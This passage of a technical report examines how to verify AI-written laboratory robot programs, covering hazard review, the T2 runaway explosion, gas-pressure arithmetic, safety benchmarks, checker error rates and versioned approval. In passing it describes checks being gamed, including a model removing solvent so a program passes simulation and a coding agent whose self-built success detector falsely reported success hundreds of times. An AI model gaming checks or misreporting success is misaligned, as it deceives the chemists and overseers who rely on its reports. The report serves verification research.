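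In Obi and colleagues' system, a language model first lists the possible hazards of a command, and software matches each hazard to a template with conditions for preventing it. If a hazard has no template, the system does not accept the command until someone writes one. This is safer than letting the command through, but it works only if the model lists the hazard. When commands were ambiguous because information was missing, the system requested help with only 28% of them, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone.

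A plain "pass" hides all of these gaps, so a checker should also list the rules it did not apply and the reason. For the repaired methyl benzoate program, the result might be:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Reactor at 40 °C or below before adding bicarbonate | Passed |
| Fresh tip for each control | Does not apply (no pipette) |
| Reactor open to the air before adding bicarbonate | Not tested (no data on the vent) |

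The last line tells the chemist to check the vent before starting the run.

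## Reviewing the chemistry for hazards

If the reactor's vent is closed when the robot adds the bicarbonate solution, the carbon dioxide cannot escape. A laboratory rule can catch this, but only if someone has anticipated it. A hazard review starts from the reaction instead. The reviewer works out how much heat and gas the mixture could release, what else might form, and whether the equipment could handle a failure.

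### What an unreviewed reaction can do

Many reactions release heat, and a warmer mixture reacts faster and releases still more. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026), which covers a simulated ethylene oxide process, describes how a lack of cooling can let this cycle get out of control, which chemists call thermal runaway. The heat can boil the solvent, burst a closed vessel and release vapour that catches fire.

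Gas can be dangerous even in small amounts. Interactive Learning Paradigms, Incorporated describes a student who saw brown fumes coming from a waste bottle, capped it and walked away. The bottle exploded a minute or two later and started a fire. The Clean Hydrogen Partnership's *explosion and fire university laboratory* describes an accident in another university laboratory, where magnesium powder and phosphoric acid produced hydrogen inside a mixer. Sparks from the mixer's shaft ignited the gas and then the magnesium, and three students died.

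A missing step can also create a dangerous product. Texas Tech University's *Oversight In Transcription Of Written Procedures Causes Explosion* describes a 2016 accident with a synthesis taken from the literature. The university believes that someone left out a precipitation step with hydrochloric acid when copying the procedure. An explosive salt formed and went off while being collected with a metal spatula, but the student had only superficial injuries. A language model can also drop a step when it transcribes a procedure, and a discrepancy check could catch the omission.

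The University of Delaware's *Laboratory Incident* reports a similar case. A student skipped the distillation that a published procedure recommended for the starting materials, and the mixture exploded when heated. In both cases, a step that might look like routine purification was important for safety.

Running a robot overnight may keep people out of danger during the run, but it also leaves nobody to smell solvent or switch off a heater. A chemist who arrives in the morning may then open a vessel that is still under pressure.

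### The T2 Laboratories explosion

A reaction can appear safe for years and then run away, as one did at a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, in December 2007. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) investigates the resulting explosion.

T2 made a petrol additive in a reactor of about 9,300 litres. In the first step, molten sodium reacted with an organic compound in the solvent diglyme. During the 175th batch, an operator reported a cooling problem, and ten minutes later the reactor burst. The explosion killed four people, injured 32 and threw debris up to a mile away.

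The Board had the recipe tested in small sealed cells, which revealed two reactions. The intended reaction gave off heat at about 177 °C. Above 199 °C, the sodium also reacted with the solvent, the temperature rose at about 1,300 °C per minute, and the cells burst. One of T2's owners, a chemist, had made about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor without seeing a runaway, but those batches never went above 193 °C, which was too cool for the second reaction.

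The one-litre reactor was also a misleading guide to how much cooling the full-size reactor would need. It needed no cooling itself, because a small vessel loses heat easily. If the two vessels had the same shape, the full-size reactor would have only about one twenty-first as much surface per litre.

T2 had warnings when three of its first ten full-scale batches released heat unexpectedly. A consultant had also said it needed a hazard and operability study, which examines what would happen if each part of a process went wrong. The Board found no evidence that T2 ever did one.

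The company had developed its process from patents, which the Board notes generally describe the chemistry but not its hazards. A program could therefore match such a source exactly and still be dangerous. Laboratory robots handle far smaller amounts, so an accident would normally do less damage, but cooling can fail in the same way.

### Accidents involving AI-written procedures

No laboratory accident appears to have been publicly traced to a procedure or robot program written by a language model. The nearest case comes from farming. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* reported in August 2026 that a farmer in Chuzhou, China, had destroyed his sesame seedlings by following a chatbot's incorrect herbicide advice without checking it.

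*Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes a safety framework for self-driving laboratories (where software plans experiments and robots run them), says that these laboratories have had incidents. Its examples include AI-recommended conditions that produced too much heat and misidentified materials that led to incompatible mixtures, but it gives no laboratory, date or reaction for any of them.

It also describes an AI-directed synthesis that made an unwanted by-product with the same molecular mass as the target. Mass spectrometry, which identifies substances by mass, could not initially distinguish the two, so the system continued with the wrong material, which mainly resulted in a failed experiment.

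The lack of a documented accident is weak evidence of safety. Few laboratories run AI-written programs, and accident records are poor. Scientific American's *Danger in School Labs*, from about 2010, reported that nobody tracked laboratory accidents as a distinct category. Even a good accident report might not mention that a language model had written the procedure.

### Calculating the heat

A reviewer can estimate the worst temperature rise by assuming that none of the heat escapes. This is the adiabatic temperature rise, and it is close to what happens when cooling fails during a fast reaction:

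temperature rise = heat released / (mass × heat capacity)

Suppose a reaction releases 50 kJ into 0.5 kg of solvent, and each kilogram of the solvent takes 2 kJ to warm by one kelvin (the same step as one degree Celsius). Ignoring the mass of the reactants:

50 kJ / (0.5 kg × 2 kJ/(kg K)) = 50 K

A mixture that starts at 25 °C could therefore reach 75 °C. If the solvent were methanol, it would begin to boil at about 65 °C and give off flammable vapour.

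With half the solvent, the rise would be 100 K. In a repair loop, a model could remove solvent to make an overfull vessel pass the simulation. The mixture would then fit the vessel but be more dangerous if the cooling failed.

The reviewer also has to know whether another reaction starts at the higher temperature. At T2 Laboratories, the reaction with the solvent started only 22 K above the intended reaction, so a rise of 50 K would have been more than enough to set it off.

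The speed of addition matters as well. If the robot adds a reagent over one minute and it reacts immediately, releasing 50 kJ, the average heat output is about 830 watts. Over 30 minutes, it is only about 28 watts, which a cooling system that removes 100 watts can handle. But slow addition helps only if the reagent reacts as it arrives. If the mixture is too cold or the stirrer has stopped, unreacted material can build up and then react all at once.

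### Calculating the gas pressure

The methyl benzoate reaction itself releases little heat. Its more serious hazard comes afterwards, when sodium bicarbonate neutralises the sulfuric acid:

H₂SO₄ + 2 NaHCO₃ → Na₂SO₄ + 2 H₂O + 2 CO₂

The 1 mL of concentrated acid (about 18 mmol) can release about 36 mmol of carbon dioxide, or 0.9 litres at room temperature and normal pressure. The 250 mL reactor contains 101 mL of liquid after the bicarbonate addition, which leaves 149 mL for the gas if the reactor is sealed:

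added pressure = 0.9 L / 0.149 L × 1 atmosphere ≈ 6 atmospheres

This adds to the one atmosphere of air already in the vessel. Some of the carbon dioxide would dissolve, so the real pressure would be lower, but ordinary laboratory glassware is not made for pressures anywhere near this high.

The 250 mL reactor fixed the overflow in the simulation, but it does not solve the pressure buildup. Even in a sealed 500 mL vessel, the gas would add more than two atmospheres of pressure, so it needs a way to escape.

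The robot also has to add the bicarbonate slowly, because nearly a litre of gas forming within seconds can carry the liquid out through the vent as foam. A 5 mL portion of saturated bicarbonate solution releases about 0.14 litres of gas, and the robot can wait for the bubbling to stop before adding the next portion. The acid runs out during the seventh portion.

Software can do this calculation without simulating the reaction in detail. It needs the amounts, the free space in the vessel and the position of the vent. It also needs the information that the two substances produce a gas, which has to come from a chemist, a reaction database or a language model.

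### How well models recognise hazards

Language models can answer many questions about laboratory safety correctly, but they are less reliable at finding the hazards in a particular situation. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. GPT-4o answered up to 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models had to list the hazards in a scenario, none scored above 70%.

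Chemistry was among the weaker subjects in the scenarios. Models averaged 70% on the most common hazards but only 53% on mistakes in carrying out the work, which are especially relevant to checking a program. They also tended to focus on a few dramatic dangers and overlook others.

GPT-4o-mini scored highest at listing hazards, with 68%, partly because it wrote longer lists. When Zhou and colleagues limited every model to the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o did better. A long list can look thorough but make the important hazard hard to spot among trivial ones. Giving models reference documents often made their answers worse.

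Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but a more recent test found a similar gap. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 164 tasks using camera views from a laboratory robot. The models had to find unsafe conditions, explain the danger and plan what the robot should do, which sometimes meant stopping or refusing. GPT-5.2 scored 76% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 92% for people, and 54% on the open-ended safety assessment, compared with 87%.

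Some of this difficulty comes from the images, which include transparent glassware and hazard symbols, so the result does not apply directly to checking a written program. GPT-5.2 also has several successors. Still, both benchmarks suggest that a reviewer should not rely on a general request to "list the hazards". Separate questions about gas, heat, pressure and ventilation would probably work better, since models did much better when they were given the possible answers.

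### Separating missing information from a conflict

A reviewer also has to decide whether the laboratory is ready to run the reaction today with the bottles and equipment it has. *ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this decision with 102 cases based on 34 published syntheses. Each case contained a fixed plan, the publication's requirements and records from the laboratory that proposed to run the plan. The model could approve the plan, escalate it to a person or reject it.

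The cases came in sets of three that differed in only one laboratory record. In one set, the plan called for 120.5 mL of a magnesium reagent, and the record of its concentration varied:

| Recorded concentration | Amount delivered | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 mol/L | 0.058 mol, as required | Approve |
| Not recorded | Unknown | Escalate |
| 0.20 mol/L | 0.024 mol, 42% of the requirement | Reject |

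Escalating a plan makes sense when a missing fact could determine whether it is acceptable. A plan with a confirmed conflict should be rejected even if other facts are missing, because no further information can make it acceptable.

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of reviewing the cases, all using versions of GPT-5.6. In the first, the strongest version, Sol, reviewed everything alone. The second used a committee called ChemConsensus, whose members specialised in subjects such as toxicology, fire safety and equipment.

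The third, ChemTriage, makes a list of requirements called a ledger and connects each one to the laboratory record that supports it. It then marks the requirement as established, unresolved or contradicted. Fixed code turns the ledger into a decision:

```
if any requirement is contradicted:       reject
otherwise, if any is unresolved:          escalate
otherwise:                                approve
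```

A ledger for the methyl benzoate program might contain these entries:

| Requirement | Laboratory record | State |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor holds at least 131 mL | 250 mL reactor installed | Established |
| Vent open during neutralisation | Vent checked and open | Established |
| Enough bicarbonate to neutralise the acid | Bottle label gives no concentration | Unresolved |

The system should escalate this plan and ask for the concentration. If the concentration on the label is 5%, 50 mL of the solution cannot neutralise all the acid, so the last entry would be contradicted and the system should reject the plan.

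ChemTriage first has a cheaper model, Terra, fill in the ledger. If Terra finds that the plan fails one of its stated success criteria, the review ends and no later stage can overturn the finding. Otherwise, Sol independently reviews the original records.

### Results of the three reviews

The results cover the cases for which each system returned a decision:

| | Single reviewer | Committee | ChemTriage |
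|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plans approved | 16% | 52% | 38% |
| Plans with a missing fact escalated | 85% | 14% | 85% |
| Conflicting plans rejected | 79% | 76% | 91% |
| Average of these three rates | 60% | 47% | 71% |
| Decisions returned, out of 102 | 98 | 86 | 100 |
| Estimated cost of all reviews | $21 | $187 | $16 |

The single reviewer escalated most plans with a missing fact, but it also escalated 81% of sound plans, so an escalation gave the chemist almost no information. Zhang and colleagues measure this with Youden's J, the share of plans with a missing fact that were escalated minus the share of sound plans that were escalated. The single reviewer's J was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 23.1 for ChemTriage. The committee's was −16.7, because it escalated sound plans more often than plans with a missing fact.

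ChemTriage was the best of the three but still far from reliable. It stopped 21 of 34 sound plans and approved six of the 66 it should have stopped. A laboratory could use it to find questions for a chemist, but its approval alone would not be enough to start a run.

The ledger seems to account for most of the improvement. On 30 separate cases used to develop the system, Sol made 25 correct decisions with a short prompt and 29 with the ledger. Terra also made 29 correct decisions with the ledger, at less than half the cost of Sol. In the main test, reviewing 37 cases a second time corrected five wrong decisions but changed four correct ones to wrong.

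### Where the reviews went wrong

The models could usually read the numbers. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one quantity at a time, Sol judged 94% of the cases correctly and Terra 98%, and both noticed every missing value. They had trouble deciding which facts mattered when given a full set of records.

Some records looked complete but lacked the decisive value. For the magnesium reagent, the certificate listed the substance and the method for measuring its concentration, but not the result. Another record showed that a high-pressure vessel was available, but did not confirm the temperature, pressure or mixing ratio for the run. The single reviewer escalated both plans, while the committee and ChemTriage approved them. In a follow-up test, writing "concentration not recorded" in the file instead of omitting the value reduced such mistakes.

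ChemTriage also made the opposite mistake. During development, it held up a sound plan because there was no X-ray measurement of the product, even though that measurement can't be made until the reaction has run. Asking Sol whether the measurement belonged before or after the synthesis resolved this case. But asking that question across the development cases corrected one decision and made another wrong.

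The committee's most worrying error came from ordinary code. One plan specified 90 °C for 24 hours, while the published procedure called for 110 °C for 48 hours and larger amounts of all three reagents. The model that weighed the specialists' reports recommended rejection. The code then discarded the specialists' objections because they were not linked to the records in the required format, and it approved the plan because no objections remained. Zhang and colleagues replayed this step with each of the three possible recommendations, and the code approved the plan every time.

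They then changed the code to preserve recommendations to stop. On a small set of development cases, wrong approvals fell from three of six to one, but unnecessary holds rose from one of four to three. This is usually a good tradeoff for a hazard review, because a chemist can still release a plan that was held unnecessarily, while a wrongly approved plan could cause an explosion.

Adding a second system that relies on the same model offers limited protection. The single reviewer and ChemTriage both relied on GPT-5.6, and in 18 of the 19 cases where both were wrong, they made the same wrong decision.

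Language models helped draft the laboratory records in the test cases, and the wording revealed some of the answers. A simple word-counting classifier given only the changed record predicted the correct decision in 92 of the 102 cases. Real laboratory notes are messier, so performance on them could be worse. The study didn't run any of the reactions, and its cases cover general readiness, such as reagent amounts and vessel ratings, as well as hazards.

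### Thermal and pressure limits in Safe-SDL

*Safe-SDL* proposes numerical limits that do not depend on a language model's judgement. For example, a reactor must stay below the maximum temperature for its materials, and its pressure must stay below 80% of the vessel's burst pressure. The sealed methyl benzoate reactor, with 6 atmospheres of added pressure, would therefore need a burst rating of more than 7.5 atmospheres above the surrounding air. Other limits cover incompatible materials, harmful vapours and the total energy stored in the laboratory's chemicals.

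For heat, the framework limits how fast the temperature may rise, and the limit becomes stricter near the maximum:

```
rate of temperature rise = (heat from reaction − heat removed)
                           / (mass × heat capacity)

permitted rate           = γ × (maximum temperature − current temperature)
```

Here the heat terms are amounts per minute, and γ sets how cautious the system is. Suppose γ is 0.1 per minute and the maximum is 80 °C. The temperature is then allowed to rise by at most 1.5 °C per minute at 65 °C, but only 0.1 °C per minute at 79 °C.

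In the earlier example, releasing 50 kJ evenly over 30 minutes would warm the solvent by about 1.7 °C per minute without cooling. To stay within the limit, the cooling system would have to remove about 3 watts of heat at 65 °C and 26 watts at 79 °C. If all the heat came in one minute, the cooling system would have to remove more than 800 watts. Software can calculate the whole temperature curve before a run and reject a program that breaks the limit, and a controller can apply the same limit to sensor readings during the run.

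A diagram in *Safe-SDL* shows a planner proposing to add all of a catalyst at once. A simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, the safety software rejects the command, and the planner changes it to dropwise addition over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention but does not name the reaction or give any measurements from a run, so the example is best read as an illustration.

The paper's evaluation does not test the limits either. It cites LabSafety Bench results showing that models miss hazards, but those results do not show that the limits would catch them. The paper leaves results from working laboratories to future versions.

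The thermal check also depends on which reactions the simulation includes. A simulation of T2's recipe that included only the intended reaction would have missed the much more violent one with the solvent. A useful test would be to give the software recipes known to cause runaway reactions and see which ones it rejects.

### Screening for controlled substances

Some reactions need review because they make drugs, explosives or toxic chemicals that the law restricts. The law also restricts some of the ingredients. *Safe-SDL* proposes blocking the synthesis of restricted compounds and allowing robots to use only approved materials. These checks would run separately from the language model, so they would still apply if someone persuaded the model to ignore its own safeguards. ChemCrow, the chemistry agent that ran syntheses on RoboRXN, already checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals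 and screens for explosive hazards.

A match on such a list should stop the run until the person responsible for the laboratory's permits has reviewed it. The language model should not be able to clear the match itself. The flagged work may still be legal and safe. Sulfuric acid, for instance, is on an international list of chemicals used in making illegal drugs, so a crude screen could flag the methyl benzoate experiment. Many laboratories also have permission to use restricted substances.

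### Hazards that need measurements or a qualified person

Software can calculate the consequences of known facts, but some of the most important facts have to come from an experiment or from someone who understands the reaction:

| Hazard | What software can calculate | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gas from a known reaction | Volume, and pressure in a closed vessel | Someone or a sensor to confirm that the vent is open |
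| Heat from the intended reaction | Temperature rise and necessary cooling | Measured heat and rate of the reaction |
| A second reaction at higher temperature | Whether the mixture could get hot enough | A test that finds where the reaction starts |
| Unexpected or unstable products | Known hazards of expected compounds | Chemical analysis and a chemist's judgement |
| Toxic or flammable vapour | Possible amount released | Ventilation data and a safety specialist |
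| A larger batch | New volumes and amounts | New heat data and a process safety review |

Chemists measure reaction heat with a calorimeter, which records the heat from a small sample. To look for a second reaction, they can warm a sample in a sealed test cell and record its temperature and pressure. These tests have their own hazards and need trained staff. The samples should include the solvent, because the solvent took part in the dangerous reaction at T2.

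For a familiar reaction on a small scale, published data and a chemist's review may be enough. If the reaction is new or could release a lot of heat, and nobody has measured how it behaves when cooling fails, the robot should not run it unattended.

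## Measuring how well the checks work

Every check described so far can accept a faulty program or reject a correct one. A laboratory choosing a pipeline needs to know how often each error happens, but most published results give only the pass rate, which doesn't measure either error rate.

### What to count

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, and chemists who haven't seen the checks' results find that 20 are faulty. The checks then sort the same 100 programs like this:

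| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 76 | 4 |
| Faulty programs | 2 | 18 |

Several rates follow from this table:

```
pass rate                      = 78 / 100 = 78%
miss rate (false passes)       =  2 / 20  = 10%
false alarm rate               =  4 / 80  =  5%
faulty share of what is passed =  2 / 78  =  2.6%
```

The share of accepted programs that are faulty matters most to the person about to start the robot, and it depends on the model as well as the checks. If a weaker model had written 60 faulty programs, the same checks would accept 6 of them along with 38 correct ones, and about 14% of the accepted programs would be faulty.

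Only the pass rate is easy to obtain, because the other three measures require an independent judgement of which programs are faulty. A check that accepted everything would have a pass rate of 100%, and a group can raise its pass rate by removing a strict check.

A large share of the outputs that pass a check can still be wrong. Li and colleagues cite a test called Planetarium, in which GPT-4o translated English descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. A parser could read 96.1% of the translations, and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A pipeline that also compares its output with the source text should do better, but we can't tell how much better from its pass rate alone.

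It is also useful to record the number of repair rounds, which shows how much the model depends on the checks, and the results of physical runs, which can reveal faults that no check was designed to find.

### ACRA's pass rate

In their main test, Pagel and colleagues used ACRA with GPT-4o to translate 150 sampled procedures, allowing up to six rounds for each. ACRA produced valid XDL for 149 (99.33%), and 142 (94.67%) also passed the discrepancy check and the simulation.

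The same checks guided the repairs and decided which translations had succeeded. The 94.67% success rate therefore measures how often the model could satisfy the checks within six rounds, not how often its programs were correct. Any of the eight programs that failed could also have been correct, because a critique agent that kept raising the same false alarm could use up all six rounds.

Even as a pass rate, the figure is uncertain because it comes from a sample. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well:

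```
p + z²/2n  ±  z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )
────────────────────────────────────────
               1 + z²/n
```

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of procedures, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 142/150 and n = 150, the range is about 90% to 97%.

This calculation assumes 150 independent results, but the procedures came from the dataset used to test CLAIRify, which contains 108 procedures according to Skreta and colleagues. At least 42 of the 150 must therefore be repeats. Pagel and colleagues describe three independent samples of 50. If each sample contained 50 different procedures chosen at random, the three together would cover about 91 different ones. If a repeated procedure always gave the same result, the 150 results would be equivalent to only about 78 independent ones, and the range would widen to about 87% to 98%.

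Repeated procedures could also make the test easier. If ACRA's example library carried over from one sample to the next, the model could have seen its own accepted program for the same procedure. A fair test would remove these matches first.

The interval also applies only to procedures like those in the dataset. Skreta and colleagues took these short, well-tested procedures from a single volume of *Organic Syntheses*. Long procedures with many cross-references, such as those in a thesis, could give quite different results.

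### The six syntheses

The physical runs are the only results in the ACRA study that test whether the chemistry works. Five of the six programs gave the intended product:

| Target compound | Robot | XDL steps | Product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A *p*-toluenesulfonate | Chemputer | 23 | Yes |
| 2-Methyl-2-(3-oxopentyl)-1,3-cyclohexanedione | Chemputer | 20 | Yes |
| 3-Methoxy-3-oxopropanoic acid | Chemputer | – | Yes |
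| Methyl 4,6-O-benzylidene-α-D-glucopyranoside | Chemputer | 22 | No |
| 4-(4-Nitrophenyl)morpholine | OT-2 | – | Yes |
| (2E)-3-[3,4-Bis(acetyloxy)phenyl]-2-propenoic acid | OT-2 | – | Yes |

The failed run was for a sugar derivative that a chemist also could not make from the published text, so the translation was probably not to blame. None of the six runs, then, is known to have failed because of translation. Pagel and colleagues chose the six to cover different kinds of document and two robots. Even if they had picked them at random from a large set of accepted programs, this result would be compatible with a translation failure rate as high as 39% at 95% confidence. The runs show that the pipeline can work from text to product, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

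Getting a product doesn't prove that the program was right. In the methyl benzoate example, a program with one extraction instead of three would leave 40% of the product in the water layer but still collect the rest, so a chemist might not suspect the program. The ACRA yields were also measured before purification, when leftover solvent or by-products can add to the weight. The group did check purity by NMR, which identifies compounds from how their atomic nuclei respond in a magnetic field. A stronger test would compare the robot's yield and purity with those of a chemist following the same text by hand.

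Larger physical tests are feasible. The Cronin Group reports that more than 50 procedures from an earlier XDL database ran successfully on Chemputers, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts.

### Planting faults

Researchers can measure a check's miss rate directly by fault injection, which means planting known faults in correct programs and counting how many the check misses. The tester starts with a program that chemists have confirmed, makes one change in each copy and submits every copy to the checks. For methyl benzoate, the set could include these changes:

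| Change to the correct program | Check that should object |
|---|---|
| An Add step names an undeclared flask | Validity check |
| The sulfuric acid is missing | Discrepancy check |
| The bicarbonate comes after the extraction | Discrepancy check |
| The reactor's heater stops at 60 °C | Simulation |
| The vent is closed during neutralisation | Hazard review |
| The methanol goes in before the benzoic acid | None |

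The harmless change in the last row tests for false alarms. The tester should also read the reason for each rejection. If the critique agent rejects the program that omits sulfuric acid because of the stirring speed, it has missed the planted fault and raised a false alarm.

Programs with several faults are a useful addition to a test set, because a checker may stop after it finds the first fault. Setty and colleagues gave AEGIS three programs with two or three faults each. Using Claude Opus 4, AEGIS found all eight faults.

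AEGIS also found all 13 planted faults in its main test. The group concludes that the checker "never misses a real bug", but 13 faults are too few to support this. If the true miss rate is m and the faults are independent, the chance of finding all 13 is:

(1 − m)¹³

This chance falls to 5% when m is about 21%. A checker that misses one fault in five would therefore still get a perfect score in about one test out of 20. The upper limit falls slowly as the number of faults grows:

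| Planted faults, none missed | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

All five language models found the same 13 faults when they had the rules. These are not 65 independent tests, because if the 13 faults were unusually easy, they were easy for every model.

The false alarm rate is even less certain. Claude Opus 4 wrongly rejected one of the nine correct programs, which fits a true rate anywhere from 2% to more than 40%. Setty and colleagues do report such ranges for a separate part of AEGIS that monitors the pipette by camera. When the monitor caught a planted failure in all five runs, they gave the range as 57% to 100%.

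Planted faults are often easier to find than real ones, because testers tend to think of obvious mistakes. The best source of realistic faults is a record of models' past mistakes, such as the missing peel step in PRISM's workflow. New models may make different mistakes, so the record needs updating.

The test itself can contain mistakes. Li and colleagues describe an audit of seven robot simulation benchmarks that found 22 bugs. One benchmark counted a bottle knocked off a table as a bottle placed in a bin. The audit's corrections raised one method's success rate on part of a benchmark from 0.4% to 53.2%, moving it from last place to first. A tester should therefore have someone else confirm both the correct programs and the planted faults.

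### When two checks miss the same faults

Adding a second check seems to make a pipeline much safer, but how much it helps depends on which faults the second check misses:

combined miss rate = miss rate of the first check × share of those misses that the second check also misses

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of 1,000 faulty programs. If their misses are independent, the second check misses 10% of the 100 programs that get past the first, so 10 get through and the combined miss rate is 1%. If both checks miss exactly the same programs, all 100 get through and the rate stays at 10%. If the second check misses half of what the first missed, 50 get through.

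Asking the same model again is a weak second check because its answers can share the same errors. For the camera monitor, Setty and colleagues asked a vision model the same question several times, with some randomness in its answers, and took the majority verdict. The answers tended to be wrong in the same way, so the majority verdict sometimes missed failures that a few answers had correctly identified. A single prompt that asked for three assessments from different points of view, and counted the run as a failure if any of them found one, worked better.

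Letting any one check block a program reduces misses but adds false alarms. If three checks each reject 5% of correct programs, together they reject about 14% if their errors are independent, and 15% if the errors never overlap.

The combined miss rate also has to be calculated separately for each kind of fault. A parser and a simulator are unlikely to misread "dry" the way a language model might, but they can't detect that misreading either. When ACRA's model leaves out a catalyst, only the discrepancy check can be expected to detect the omission. The combined miss rate for that fault is then the critique agent's miss rate, however good the other two checks are.

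To measure how much the checks overlap, a tester can run every check on every planted fault, even after an earlier check has rejected the program. This isn't possible when the parser can't read the program, because the simulator then can't run it.

### Repairing against a fallible check

Each round of repair is another chance for the model to write a correct program, but also for the check to accept a faulty one.

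Take a difficult procedure for which only 10% of the model's drafts are correct. Suppose the check accepts all correct drafts and misses 10% of faulty ones. In each round, 10% of drafts pass correctly, 9% pass despite a fault, and 81% go back for repair. To keep the calculation simple, assume that feedback doesn't improve the next draft. For 100 such procedures, the results would be:

| | One round | Up to six rounds |
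|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted | 10 | 38 |
| Faulty programs accepted | 9 | 34 |
| No program accepted | 81 | 28 |
| Pass rate | 19% | 72% |

The pass rate nearly quadruples, but almost half of the accepted programs are faulty. For an easy procedure, where 90% of drafts are correct, only about 1% of accepted programs would be faulty. Real feedback should improve the drafts, so the loop would normally do better than this. However, if a model changes only what the check flags, the remaining faults will increasingly be ones the check can't detect.

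Evidence for this selection effect comes mainly from robots that handle objects. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a robot's control software to score well with a learned judge. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which it handled the wrong object rose by 10.9 points. The judge was worse than guessing at telling these failures from successes. When the researchers instead used the simulator's record of task completion, wrong-object failures rose by 1.6 points, which could have been due to chance.

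A judge can also become less reliable even when it isn't used to guide the changes. In another experiment in the survey, researchers adjusted a robot's control program using successes confirmed by the simulator, and the success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. Before the adjustment, a separate vision model accepted 31.1% of failures in which the object was left hovering at a tray. Afterward, it accepted 50.0% of the few such failures that remained, because more of them were in a position where the gap was hard to detect. The miss rate measured before the adjustment was therefore no longer accurate.

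False passes do more damage when a system learns from them. One coding agent in the survey built its own success detector and calibrated it on 16 attempts. The detector later reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent saved these results as facts, and its final score was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs with the same setup. ACRA's library of accepted programs creates a similar risk.

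These experiments involve visual judges and robot movements, so their numbers don't apply to chemistry programs. Li and colleagues write that nobody has systematically measured the effect in searches for better programs. They also found no study of how many changes accepted by a complete loop later fail an independent check. The miss rate for a synthesis pipeline therefore has to come from programs that have been through the repair loop, because a test on first drafts could make the checks look better than they are.

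### A test for a synthesis pipeline

A laboratory could measure all of this with about 100 procedures and a few weeks of work:

1. **Set aside new procedures.** Use each procedure once, and include long and badly written ones. Remove any that appear in the prompts or the example library, and keep the library fixed during the test. Developers shouldn't see the results until they have finished adjusting the system. In one robot project that Li and colleagues describe, revised programs repeatedly improved on the eight layouts used for development without improving on the test layouts.

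2. **Save every draft.** For each round, record the program, the result of each check and the changes the model made. Report the pass rate after the first round as well as the final one, along with the average number of repairs.

3. **Plant faults.** Use at least 59 for each kind of fault that matters, so that a perfect score puts the miss rate below 5%. Add a similar number of harmless changes to measure false alarms.

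4. **Have two chemists review the programs blind.** Mix accepted programs with rejected drafts, and hide the checks' verdicts. Each chemist should compare the program with the source procedure and mark every fault and how serious it is. Asking only which of two programs is better, as Skreta and colleagues did for their headline comparison, can't show whether either one is correct. Their experts also gave more weight to missing actions than to wrong ones when choosing.

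5. **Run a random sample on the robot.** Draw it from the accepted programs after the hazard review, and have a chemist carry out the same procedures by hand. Record every attempt, and separate failures of the program from failures of the equipment or the published method.

Two reviewers are necessary because people disagree, and even experts miss things, as the AutoLabs tests showed. Li and colleagues cite a test in which three people judged the same 30 simulated tasks and accepted 80%, 63% and 41% of them. A third chemist can settle disagreements, and the report should state how often the reviewers disagreed.

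Reviewing takes most of the time. If a program takes 20 minutes to review, 60 accepted programs take each chemist 20 hours, and the rejected drafts add to that. If the chemists found faults in 3 of the 60, the true share of faulty programs among those accepted would probably be between 2% and 14%.

Physical runs are even slower, and 20 runs without a program fault would only put the failure rate below about 14%. The laboratory can keep adding to this sample during normal work by randomly choosing some accepted programs to repeat by hand.

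## Releasing a checked program to the robot

After a program passes its checks, someone can still start an edited version, connect the wrong bottle or use a robot with a cracked syringe. The last steps before a run look for such mistakes:

| Step | What it can reveal that the earlier checks can't | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the program version | An edit made after the checks | A working system in physics |
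| List every change from the source procedure | A choice the chemist would reject | Inference from ACRA's changes |
| Obtain approval | Facts that only people in the laboratory know | Working systems and US regulations |
| Confirm the physical setup | A missing or misplaced item | Camera systems for liquid handlers |
| Rehearse with water | Leaks, blockages and wrong positions | Manufacturers' instructions |
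| Begin at small scale | Unexpected heat, or no product | Mostly inference |

Nobody appears to have tested these steps together on AI-written synthesis programs.

### Tying approval to an exact version

Suppose a chemist approves a methyl benzoate program that adds the bicarbonate solution in portions. A colleague later changes this to a single 50 mL addition to save time but keeps the file name. If the approval is tied only to the file name, the robot will run the dangerous version.

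The release software uses a cryptographic hash to check that the program has not changed since it was approved. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one character in the file produces a different hash. The software calculates the hash at approval and again at the start of the run, and does not start the run if the two differ.

The XDL file alone is not enough, because it compiles into different commands on a different hardware graph. An approval record should cover everything that affects what the robot does, as in this made-up example:

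```
program          methyl_benzoate.xdl    fingerprint a91f...
hardware graph   chemputer_2.json       fingerprint 07c4...
run settings     full scale, rehearsal off
XDL software     version 2.1
approved by      name, date and time
meaning          translation and hazards reviewed
```

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, describe a working system of this kind for different hardware. The group, from Duke University and the University of Maryland, holds single charged atoms in place and controls them with lasers. A language model writes the control programs. Each command it sends must carry an authorization token, a digital permit valid only for that exact command. An automatically issued token works once, so the model can't reuse it for an edited command.

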